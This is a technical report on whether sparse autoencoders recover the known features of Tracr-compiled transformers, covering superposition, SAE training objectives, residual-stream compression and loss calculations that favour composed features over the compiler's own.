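# Testing Sparse Autoencoders Against the Known Features of Compiled Transformers

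## Sparse autoencoders and the need for a known answer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It is meant to break that activity into parts that a person can examine one at a time. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run SAEs on production models. Researchers have never been able to check directly whether an SAE has found the real parts of a language model's activity, because nobody knows in advance what those parts are. Compiled transformers are a small class of models whose parts are known beforehand, because a compiler writes their weights from a human-written program.

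### Activations, features and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer reads these vectors, computes a result and adds it back to them. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and earlier layers store results in it for later layers to use. The numbers the network computes internally for a particular input are its activations.

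A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in Arabic. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were not confident in any of them. Most researchers in the field work on the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is a weighted sum of their directions, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where f₁ is the direction of the first feature and a₁ is how strongly it is present.

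These directions need not line up with the individual coordinates of the vector, and in the residual stream there is no reason to expect them to. As Elhage and colleagues explain, one could apply any invertible linear map to the residual stream, undo it in the weights that read from the stream, and get a model that behaves identically but has completely different coordinates. There is more reason to expect individual neurons inside an MLP layer to be meaningful, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but they too are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

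A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. A network can use these, with some interference between features. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

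The arithmetic of a regular pentagon shows why this works and where it fails. Each read-out in the table is the dot product of the activation vector with a feature's direction, which is the simplest way for a later layer to measure how strongly that feature is present.

| Feature | Direction | Read-out when only feature 1 is active | Read-out when features 1 and 3 are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.19 |
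| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | −0.50 |

A later layer can get the right answer for feature 1 alone by ignoring everything at or below 0.31, but this fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. Their sum is the vector (0.19, 0.59), which is exactly feature 2 at strength 0.62, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the vector alone. Superposition therefore relies on such combinations being rare, which is why it goes together with sparsity, the condition that only a few features are active at a time.

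In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point out that a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition, and that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

### The autoencoder and its loss

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to learn the directions from many examples. Signal processing and neuroscience had a name for this problem, dictionary learning, long before anyone applied it to language models. The dictionary is the set of directions. An SAE learns one together with a fast rule for deciding which entries to use on each input:

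z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector. The encoder, the first line, multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. The decoder, the second line, rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec, which make up the dictionary. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on the activations of 512 neurons. Many papers also call the latents "features", which makes it easy to confuse what the SAE learned with what the model is supposed to represent.

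Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large sample of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the L1 of the latents, which is the sum of their activation sizes. What one would really like to keep small is L0, the number of latents active on an input, but L0 changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it.

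L1 is an imperfect proxy for sparsity in two ways. First, an SAE can lower the penalty without becoming sparser. If it halves every activation in z and doubles the length of every dictionary direction, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty falls by half. The usual remedy is to hold the directions at unit length. Second, L1 reduces the activations of latents that should be active, an effect known as shrinkage. If one latent points exactly along a feature of strength 1, its share of the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's activation is therefore 0.9 instead of 1.

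Much of the later work on SAE design is an attempt to control sparsity without these side effects. Four variants matter for what follows:

- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took up for language models, keeps the k largest latents on each input, sets the rest to zero and needs no L1 term.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the same limit to a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more than k latents and another fewer.
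- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, switches a latent off below a learned threshold and penalises L0 itself, using an approximate gradient.
- Matryoshka SAEs, the subject of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and require each of them to reconstruct the input without the latents outside it.

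### What a low loss leaves open

All of these objectives reward close reconstruction and few active latents. None of them depends on what the model does with the activations afterwards. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE could therefore, in theory, learn structure that exists in the training data but has no bearing on how the network works.

A dictionary can achieve perfect reconstruction and sparsity without revealing anything about the features. Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation vector. It reconstructs every input exactly with a single latent, and they call it "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Real dictionaries are far from that limit, but the pentagon has a milder version of this problem. Suppose an SAE has the five correct directions and receives the vector for features 1 and 3. The correct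 explanation uses two latents and has an L1 of 2. Feature 2 alone, at strength 0.62, reconstructs the vector just as exactly with one latent and an L1 of 0.62, so the wrong explanation scores better on the training objective for that input.

Experiments also show that an SAE can reconstruct its data well without finding the true directions. In 2022 researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, trained simple SAEs on artificial vectors built from directions they had chosen. The SAEs found those directions when the penalty was well chosen, but when it was too weak they could reconstruct the vectors well and still learn the wrong directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent designs under harsher conditions. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions while accounting for 71% of the variance in the data.

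Both groups could find this out only because they had made the data. Nobody has a list of the true features of an ordinary language model, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, some of it impressive. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One latent responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Such a latent very likely reflects something in the model. Still, a readable latent may be one of several that the model uses for the same thing, or a blend of variables that the model keeps separate. Templeton and colleagues write that they have no gold-standard way to judge a dictionary and use the training loss as a proxy.

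Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence. Bricken and colleagues removed the contribution of a latent for Arabic script from the activations, and the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. This ties the latent to the model's behaviour and answers much of the worry that it reflects structure found only in the data. But it does not quite show that the latent is one of the model's own variables. In the pentagon, the vector for features 1 and 3 together equals the false latent, feature 2 at strength 0.62, so subtracting that latent leaves nothing. The intervention would have a large effect on the model's later computation, even though feature 2 was never present.

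Another approach is to list features that a good dictionary should contain and look for them. Gao and colleagues tested how well the single best latent could predict the label in each of 61 classification tasks. The test takes little compute, but they note that it rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A model may not represent "positive sentiment" as a single variable, in which case the absence of such a latent is not an error in the SAE.

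SAEs can also score about as well on the standard measures when parts of them are barely trained. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on a measure of how interpretable the latents are, against 0.90 for normally trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. The comparison undermines the use of these scores as proof that an SAE has found the right parts, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. One of the restricted versions lets each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random start has fallen to 0.8. A unit vector at that limit has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to its start, which leaves plenty of room to learn something.

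There is therefore a strong case for testing SAEs on models whose features are known, and people who build SAEs have long done so. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to show whether an autoencoder was working but found none satisfactory, and they describe toy models with known features as crucial to their early progress. More recent benchmarks generate artificial activations on a larger scale. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides the true feature directions and their strengths on every sample, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses that benchmark to check whether commonly used scores track real quality.

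Artificial activations have limitations too. A researcher makes them by drawing some directions at random, deciding how often each one appears, and adding them up. No later layer reads the result, so the directions are "true" only in the sense that the data came from them. The data also usually have the form that SAEs assume, a sparse sum of directions.

### Programs turned into transformers

A compiled model performs a computation, and its features are known in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler, built at Google DeepMind, that turns a program in RASP into the weights of a transformer that executes it. RASP is a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to mirror what transformers can do. Operations on each token separately become MLP layers, and operations that gather information from other positions become attention heads. One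 example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It first marks each token as x or not x, then averages those marks over the current and earlier positions, so the input "x a c x" gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP layer writes the mark into the residual stream and an attention head reads it to compute the average. Tracr assigns every variable its own place in the residual stream, so the directions and the layers that use them are known exactly.

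Lindner and colleagues built the compiler partly to test interpretability methods. They compared the usual situation in the field to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape. They also showed how to compress a compiled model into fewer dimensions so that its variables overlap, and suggested dictionary learning as one way to try to separate them.

They describe success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Compiled models are simpler than trained ones and more likely to fit researchers' existing ideas about transformers, and a method may do well by exploiting these differences. Other methods might do badly because they depend on properties that trained models have and compiled ones lack. An SAE that fails on a compiled model may therefore have failed because the model is unlike those it was designed for, even though the model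 is easier in some respects.

This leaves two questions about whether SAEs trained only on a compiled model's activations find the variables in its program, and whether anyone should expect them to. The second question matters because the program is one correct description of what the model computes, and the SAE's loss does not refer to it. If a different dictionary reconstructs the same activations as accurately and with as few latents, a mismatch with the program could be a defect of the SAE, or it could mean that the activations alone do not determine the program's variables.

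## What a compiled model is known to represent, before and after compression

The example program from the previous section, which computes the fraction of x's among the tokens so far, is called frac_prevs. It has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

RASP supplies `tokens` and `indices`, which hold the token and the position number at each position. The first line computes `is_x`, which is 1 where the token is x and 0 elsewhere. The second builds a selector, a table of which positions each position attends to. The condition "<=" selects the position itself and every earlier one. The third line averages `is_x` over the selected positions. The compiled model is small enough to list everything it represents.

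### Fourteen known features

Tracr first works out which values each variable can take. It can do this because the vocabulary and maximum input length are fixed at compile time. In Lindner and colleagues' example, the vocabulary is a, b, c and x, and an input has at most five tokens.

Tracr then chooses between two ways of storing a variable. A categorical variable gets a one-hot encoding, with one dimension for each possible value, exactly one of which is set to 1. A numerical variable gets a single dimension, and the entry there is the variable's value. Variables are categorical by default, but the operations in the program often determine the encoding. Tracr's attention heads can only compare categorical variables, so the position numbers have to be one-hot. The program averages is_x over positions, which only makes sense for numbers, so is_x has one dimension.

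Each variable's dimensions are orthogonal to those of every other variable, and Tracr reserves them throughout the network, even if only one layer uses them. For frac_prevs, the total is 14 dimensions. The table lists them with their final contents for the input "x a c x". Tracr requires a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS) in front of every input.

| Dimensions | Filled by | BOS | x | a | c | x |
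|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens:a, tokens:b, tokens:c, tokens:x, tokens:bos, tokens:pad | Input embedding | bos | x | a | c | x |
| indices:0, indices:1, indices:2, indices:3, indices:4 | Input embedding | none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| one | Input embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| is_x | First MLP layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | Second attention layer | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

For the one-hot variables, the table gives the value whose dimension is set to 1. Each of the 14 dimensions is a known feature.

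The model has four layers, and two of them do nothing:

1. The input embedding fills 12 of the 14 dimensions.
2. The first attention layer changes nothing. Tracr's models always alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, and this program has no work for attention at that point.
3. The first MLP layer acts as a lookup table from tokens to is_x and writes a 1 at both x's.
4. The second attention layer computes the average. Its head gives the same high score to every selected position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. At the token c, for example, the weights are 1/3 each on x, a and c, so the head writes (1 + 0 + 0)/3.
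5. The second MLP layer changes nothing, and the model reads its answer from the frac_prevs dimension.

No layer in this program erases anything. By the end, the residual stream at the last x is

tokens:x + indices:3 + one + is_x + ½ frac_prevs

where each name stands for the unit vector along that dimension. Five of the 14 features are active here, and four at the a and the c. That is a much larger share than anyone expects of the features in a language model, where the argument for superposition depends on most features being absent most of the time.

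### Constants, spare parts and duplicates

Some of these features are odd things to ask an interpretability method to find.

The dimension called `one` is the clearest case. It equals 1 at every position of every input, so it carries no information about the input, but the model still uses it. MLP layers need a constant to add an offset, and attention heads use it to give BOS a score from every position. Heads need this score because a RASP selector may select nothing, while softmax weights must add up to one. When a selector selects nothing, the head attends to BOS.

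The dimensions for a, b and c vary with the input, but the program only checks whether a token is x, so no later computation depends on which of the other letters it was. The tokens:pad dimension marks the padding added to shorter inputs, so it stays at zero on any dataset without padding.

A compiled model can even have a feature that never occurs. Tracr infers a variable's possible values with simple rules that may include values the variable never takes. In sort_unique, another example program, the variable target_pos counts how many tokens in the input are smaller than a given one. Tracr gives it six dimensions, for the values 0 to 5. No token is smaller than itself, so with at most five tokens the count can't go above 4. An SAE therefore shouldn't be expected to find target_pos:5 in a test, because that feature is absent from the data.

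Once the first MLP layer has run, is_x and tokens:x are duplicates, with the same value at every position. Lindner and colleagues point out that they are still not quite the same feature, since is_x is empty in the earlier layers. But someone who sees only the activations after that MLP layer cannot tell the two directions apart, because they switch on and off together.

Because of these overlaps, the final activations span at most ten dimensions, although the compiler lists 14 features. The token dimensions always add up to `one`, and so do the index dimensions together with tokens:bos, because BOS has no position number. Given these two sums, the duplicate and the empty padding dimension, four of the 14 coordinates can be computed from the other ten.

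### Why the uncompressed model is only a sanity check

In a freshly compiled model, each known feature is one coordinate of the vector. Feature 1 is the first number, feature 2 is the second, and so on. A method that returned the coordinates unchanged would recover all 14 features perfectly, so a perfect score on this model can't show that an SAE can separate mixed features.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the features' alignment with the axes is unrealistic and that one can interpret such a model just by looking at its residual stream. The simplest remedy they suggest is to rotate the coordinates, which would stop a method that only reads off coordinates from working. Rotation would make little difference to an SAE, because the features would still be perpendicular and the SAE loss does not change when one rotates the activations and the dictionary together.

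Testing SAEs on the uncompressed model is still useful. No two of its features overlap, so if an SAE fails there, the cause must be the data, the objective or the training, not superposition. But testing whether SAEs can do what people designed them to do requires a model that stores known features in superposition.

### Squeezing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues propose compressing the compiled model's residual stream with a learned linear map from D dimensions (14 for frac_prevs) to a smaller number d. In this report, the compression matrix W is D by d, with one row w_i for each known feature. The paper's text also describes W as D by d, but its label for the heat map of overlaps between features, WᵀW, fits a d by D matrix.

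Let h be the row of D numbers that the layers have written so far, with one entry for each known feature. The compressed model stores

c = hW = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_D w_D

which has only d numbers. This has the same form as the weighted sum of feature directions that SAEs assume, so the rows of W are the true dictionary of the compressed model. If feature 3 is active at strength 1, the compressed residual stream contains w₃. The length of a row matters as well as its direction, because a feature whose row has shrunk to almost nothing is one that the compressed model has dropped.

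The model then runs as follows:

1. The embedding produces its usual D numbers, and W maps them into the compressed stream.
2. Before a layer runs, the model multiplies the stream by Wᵀ, which turns it back into D numbers.
3. The layer does its original computation on those numbers.
4. W maps the layer's output into d dimensions, and the model adds it to the stream.
5. After the last layer, Wᵀ maps the stream back to D numbers, from which the model reads its answer.

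The same W serves at every point, and nothing else in the model changes. All the weights that Tracr wrote stay frozen.

When a layer reads feature i, it gets

h_i‖w_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} h_j (w_j · w_i)

The first term is the feature itself and the second is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with w_i. WWᵀ contains all of these products. It would be the identity matrix if there were no interference and nothing were lost, but that is impossible when d is smaller than D, because its rank is at most d.

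Training looks for the W whose errors do the least harm. It minimises the average over inputs of

output loss + Σ_ℓ ‖o_ℓ − ô_ℓ‖²

where o_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ in the original model and ô_ℓ is the output of the same layer in the compressed one. The output loss compares the final answers, using squared error for a number such as a fraction and cross-entropy for a category. The second term is there to keep the compressed model working in the same way as the original, step by step. Lindner and colleagues weight the two terms equally and report that other weightings gave similar results. Each run took 300,000 training steps and between one and four hours on two processor cores.

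Interference is especially harmful in attention scores. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax so that unselected tokens get almost no weight, but this also multiplies any errors by 100. If two tokens should have equal scores and interference makes them differ by 0.05, the difference becomes 5, and one token gets about 150 times the weight of the other. Tracr wrote its layers for exact inputs, but after compression they run on approximate ones, and training can adjust only W to compensate.

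Lindner and colleagues mention ways to loosen this setup, such as using a different matrix for each layer, using separate matrices for reading and writing, or training some of the other weights. They say more freedom might produce a more realistic model but would weaken the guarantee that the model still runs the original program. The rigid version is easier to use for testing SAEs because one matrix gives the directions for every layer.

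### What survives in frac_prevs

The compressed frac_prevs model works essentially as well as the original down to about d = 6, and its error grows below that. The program uses at least eight features (tokens:x, is_x, frac_prevs and the five position numbers). Eight directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so at d = 6 some of the features must overlap or be missing without much damage to the answer.

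Lindner and colleagues looked directly at the overlaps between features at d = 8. The three features that matter most, tokens:x, is_x and frac_prevs, mostly have their own dimensions. The model discards tokens:a, tokens:b and tokens:c. The position numbers share dimensions, and their directions are not perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in their toy networks, where important features had their own directions and rarely active ones shared directions. The position numbers are good candidates for sharing because exactly one of them is active at any token. In the pentagon described earlier, features 1 and 3 together produced exactly the vector for feature 2 at lower strength. Two values of the same one-hot variable can't combine to cause that confusion because they are never active together, but they can still interfere with features of other variables.

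The directions for the duplicate variables tokens:x and is_x partly overlap, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to the two variables carrying similar information. The overlap might save space. Suppose, for illustration, that the dot product of the two rows is 0.3 and is_x has a squared length of 0.7. At an x, the token alone already produces a reading of 0.3 on is_x. When the MLP layer adds is_x, the reading rises to 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, which is correct. Interference usually adds error, but here it supplies part of the right answer, an effect that could not have appeared in the toy networks. For an SAE test, this means that two of the known directions point partly the same way and, in the later layers, are always active together.

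Lindner and colleagues also compressed the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They report that the learned matrix W, unlike PCA, keeps the features the task requires and drops the irrelevant ones. The two might differ because a feature the task requires can vary less than an irrelevant one. If inputs consist of five tokens drawn evenly from a, b, c and x, then tokens:a, which the program ignores, has a variance of about 0.19. The variance of frac_prevs, which is the answer to the task, is only about 0.09 on average, because it is a mean over several tokens and means fluctuate less. PCA does not take into account what later layers do with the activations, whereas the training of W depends on it.

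For frac_prevs at d = 8, a reasonable list of true features is the compiler's list minus the three discarded letters, with the rows of W as directions. It is less clear how hard a test of superposition this is. Much of the reduction from 14 dimensions to eight comes from dropping features the program doesn't need and merging things that were already redundant, and the clearest overlap is among the five position numbers. Other researchers measured superposition in compressed models more carefully in 2025, and Google DeepMind itself later had difficulties with compression. Both bear on the SAE tests discussed below.

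### When the compressed model changes its encoding

The second program that Lindner and colleagues compressed, sort_unique, gave a less reassuring result. It sorts a list of distinct numbers by computing target_pos for each token, which is the number of smaller tokens in the list. (The paper's text describes the count this way, and it fits position numbers starting at 0, but the printed code compares tokens with "<=", which would also count the token itself.) The second attention layer then matches each count to a position number and moves the token there. For the input 3 5 4 2, the counts are 1, 3, 2 and 0, so the 3, for example, moves to position 1.

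The compiled model needs 25 dimensions for this. The first attention layer computes 1/(1 + w), where w is the number of smaller tokens, and stores it in a single numerical dimension. The first MLP layer recovers w from this value and writes it as a one-hot vector in the six target_pos dimensions. It has to be one-hot because the next attention layer compares it with the position numbers.

After compression, the model still sorts almost perfectly. But when Lindner and colleagues compared the layer outputs of the original and compressed models, the average cosine similarity stayed at around 0.8, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. They traced the discrepancy to the variable target_pos. The original model represents it as a categorical variable, using a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seems to represent it as a numerical one, using the size of the activation along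 a single dimension to encode the position.

The paper says only that the evidence "suggests" this. The inference rests on the layer outputs, and the paper does not explain how the new encoding works. The compiled model already stores the count as a single number, in the dimension for 1/(1 + w), which may have made a numerical encoding easy to learn. The result is striking because the setup seemed to leave little room for it. Every layer had its original weights, and the loss penalised any departure from the original layer outputs.

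The compiler's list of known features may not match the model after compression. The list has six features for target_pos, one per value. If the compressed model instead uses one direction with varying strength, an SAE that learns one latent for it describes the model correctly, but a test based on the list would mark six features as missing. An SAE could also split the range of that one number into several latents that look like the one-hot values, and the same test might count these latents as matches for variables that the model no longer has.

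The compiler's labels specify where each coordinate goes and what it contains. The first still holds exactly after compression, since whatever a layer writes in coordinate i enters the stream along w_i. The labels guarantee the contents only for the uncompressed model, where target_pos:3 is 1 when three tokens are smaller and 0 otherwise. In a compressed model, the contents have to be checked for every program and every value of d. High accuracy on the task doesn't establish that they are unchanged, as sort_unique shows. A high average cosine isn't quite enough either, because an average over many faithful variables can hide a single altered one. The safest procedure would be to compare the two models coordinate by coordinate and score SAEs only on the features that match.

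Lindner and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They write that the compiler's annotations "no longer serve as the exact ground truth" and call this a setback for adding compression to the compiler. They also see an opportunity, since such discrepancies might show how neural networks tend to represent a computation. That is a fair point about compression in general, but the discrepancies are mostly a drawback for testing SAEs, because the appeal of a compiled model was that nobody would have to reverse-engineer it to find out what it represents.

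### Training a model to follow the program

Compression changes only the residual stream. The layers keep their hand-written weights, most of which are zero, and a component that did nothing before compression still does nothing afterwards. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, took this as a reason to get realistic weights in another way. They train an ordinary transformer from scratch and use the compiled model as a pattern for how it should compute. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 85 models trained to follow Tracr programs. An 86th follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had identified in GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, for indirect object identification. (In that task the model has to work out, for example, that the sentence "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary".)

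Training on correct answers alone could produce a new model that uses a different method. Gupta and colleagues therefore pair each component of the compiled model, meaning an attention head or an MLP layer, with one in the new model, and train with swaps, which replace a component's output on one input with its output on another. For example, suppose the compiled model runs frac_prevs on "x a c x", but the output of the MLP layer that computes is_x is replaced by its output on "a x c a". The marks are now 0, 1, 0, 0 instead of 1, 0, 0, 1, so the answer becomes 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The new model has to give the same answer after the same swap in the paired MLP layer. If it does so reliably, that layer must carry the information in is_x.

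An earlier version of this technique, interchange intervention training, did not swap the activations of components without a partner. Gupta and colleagues found that these components could then do part of the computation. They added a penalty for any change in the output when an unpaired component's activations are swapped, and call the result strict interchange intervention training. They trained the 16 models they evaluated in most detail until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on the validation data.

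The weights do look much more natural. For frac_prevs, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix with that of a normally trained transformer. The KL divergence (zero for identical distributions) was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for theirs.

Their ground truth also has limits, and frac_prevs is one of the worse cases. Swapping any single component outside the intended circuit changed at most 9% of this model's outputs by 0.05 or more. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced all of those components with their average activations at once, no outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, about 29% stayed within 0.1, and 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a large margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. They point out that numerical tasks are especially sensitive to this test, and that replacing so many activations at once can push a model into states it never normally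 reaches. Still, it's hard to rule out that the "unused" parts of this model jointly contribute something. For models they added later, they swapped several components outside the circuit at a time during training to discourage such backup behaviour.

For SAEs there is a more basic limitation. The known answer in InterpBench covers which heads and MLP layers do what, but not the directions they write along. A certain MLP layer is known to carry is_x, but training could have put it along any direction in the residual stream, spread it over several, or mixed it with something else. Gupta and colleagues say that a good feature-finding method should recover the values computed at each step, and one could test this by training an SAE on the layer's output and checking whether some latent is active exactly when the token is x. But one couldn't compare the latent's direction with a known one, because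 InterpBench has no counterpart to the rows of W.

They decided against evaluating SAEs because each model performs a single small task and, in their view, has too few features to show superposition or support meaningful conclusions about SAEs. For future work, they suggest pairing variables with subspaces of the activations instead of whole heads, which would provide some of the missing information about geometry.

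## What a sparse autoencoder's objective prefers on compiled activations

There is little reason to expect an SAE to recover the compiler's features unless a dictionary containing them has the lowest training loss, or close to it. On a compiled model, the activations take few distinct values, so one can check this by calculating any proposed dictionary's loss by hand, without training an SAE. The compiler's own dictionary often does not have the lowest loss. Calculations with no named source are original. Unless stated otherwise, they use the loss given earlier, ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with dictionary directions of length 1.

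### Four exact dictionaries for a token and a position

Take the token (a, b, c or x) and the position (0 to 4), which the input embedding writes in frac_prevs, and ignore the other variables. Suppose all 20 combinations are equally common. Each activation is then

x = e_token + e_position

where the nine vectors e are perpendicular and have length 1. For the token c at position 2, x has a 1 in tokens:c, a 1 in indices:2 and zeros elsewhere.

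Many dictionaries reconstruct all 20 vectors exactly. Four are enough to show the problem:

- **Compiler's:** There is one latent for each token and each position. Every input activates two of them, each at strength 1.
- **Centred:** There is again one latent per value, but the decoder's offset b_dec, a fixed vector added to every reconstruction, holds the average activation. That average is 1/4 in each token dimension and 1/5 in each position dimension. The latents supply only what is left. For the token c, this is 3/4 in its own dimension and −1/4 in the other three, a vector of length 0.87. For a position, the length is 0.89.
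- **Pair:** There is one latent for each of the 20 combinations, pointing along e_token + e_position. Every input activates one latent at strength √2, or about 1.41, which is the length of the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors.
- **Default:** The offset holds one token and one position, say x and 0, and the latents represent departures from them. The latent for c points along e_c − e_x. The token differs from the default on 3/4 of inputs and the position on 4/5, so an average of 1.55 latents are active.

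An SAE can only use a dictionary if its encoder, a linear map followed by ReLU, can compute the latent activations, which it can in all four cases. In the table, t and p are the entries of x for the latent's own token and position.

| Dictionary | Latents | Encoder | Mean L0 | Mean L1 | Loss at λ = 0.2 | Cosine with nearest known feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler's | 9 | t or p | 2 | 2.00 | 0.38 | 1 |
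| Centred | 9 | 0.87t or 0.89p | 2 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.87 or 0.89 |
| Pair | 20 | √2 · ReLU(t + p − 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Default | 7 | √2 · t or √2 · p | 1.55 | 2.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

The loss column accounts for shrinkage. With the directions and offset held fixed, the best activation for a latent of exact strength s is s − λ/2, and the latent then contributes λs − λ²/4 to the loss. The encoder can produce these activations by subtracting another 0.1.

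Two of the alternatives, the centred dictionary and the pair dictionary, have a lower loss than the compiler's dictionary. The centred latents differ from the compiler's only in direction. They are active on the same inputs, so a person who looked at those inputs would label them correctly. The pair dictionary has five latents for the token c, one for each position, instead of a single latent, and a person would have to notice what the five have in common.

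The compiler's dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss. If the offset moves slightly towards the average, for example to 0.05 in each token dimension, the reconstruction is still exact with token latents at a strength of only 0.95. An SAE that started training with the compiler's dictionary would therefore tend to move away from it. This argument depends on the offset, which some SAEs lack. Without an offset, the centred and default dictionaries are unavailable, but the pair dictionary still has a lower loss than the compiler's.

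L1 favours pairs because of the triangle inequality. The active latents build a vector from unit-length directions, so their strengths must add up to at least the vector's length. A single latent that points straight at the vector reaches this minimum. If the pair dictionary also puts the average activation in its offset, its L1 is √1.55, or about 1.24, and no exact dictionary for these 20 inputs has a lower mean L1.

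The calculation ranks dictionaries by their loss, but a trained SAE need not end up at the one with the lowest loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occurred only together with others. In the simplest case, with two such features, the best solution in theory merges them. None of the 200 SAEs merged a pair by the study's definition, and none recovered the full dictionary.

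### Composed features in toy models

Well before anyone applied the idea to compiled models, Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that L1 could lead an SAE to learn common combinations of features at the expense of rare individual ones. Suppose an SAE has latents for two common features and one latent to spare. It can use the spare latent for a third, rarer feature or for the combination of the first two.

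For perpendicular features of strength 1, a latent for the rare feature lowers the loss by (1 − λ/2)² each time that feature occurs. A latent for the combination lowers it by 0.586λ − λ²/4 each time the two common features occur together. At λ = 0.2, the latent for the combination lowers the total loss more if the combination is more than about 7.6 times as common as the rare feature. At λ = 0.5, the combination only has to be about 2.4 times as common. So the risk grows with the penalty, as Till expected, and it is greatest when features differ a lot in frequency.

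*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tested this idea with data much like the token and position example. Each input contained one feature from each of two groups of two. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the members of each group pointing in opposite directions, and the experimenters trained SAEs on the compressed activations. In the first experiment, the two active features always had equal strength. Five SAEs with the same settings mostly learned directions for combinations of features, and only one of the five found any of the original features.

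A reader's comment on the post explained this with the comparison above. If both features have strength A, representing them takes a total activation of 2A with the original directions but only √2 A with the combined direction. The experimenters agreed, and conceded that the "true" features of this dataset were not the ones they had intended. Since every data point was a combination, the combinations were arguably the dataset's natural features.

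The second experiment is harder to dismiss because the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, yet the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. The combinations still have a slightly lower L1 on average. For strengths a and b, the original directions give an L1 of a + b, which averages 1, while two neighbouring diagonals give √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94. When 75% of inputs contained only one feature, more of the SAEs found the original directions, though not reliably and with no clear pattern across settings.

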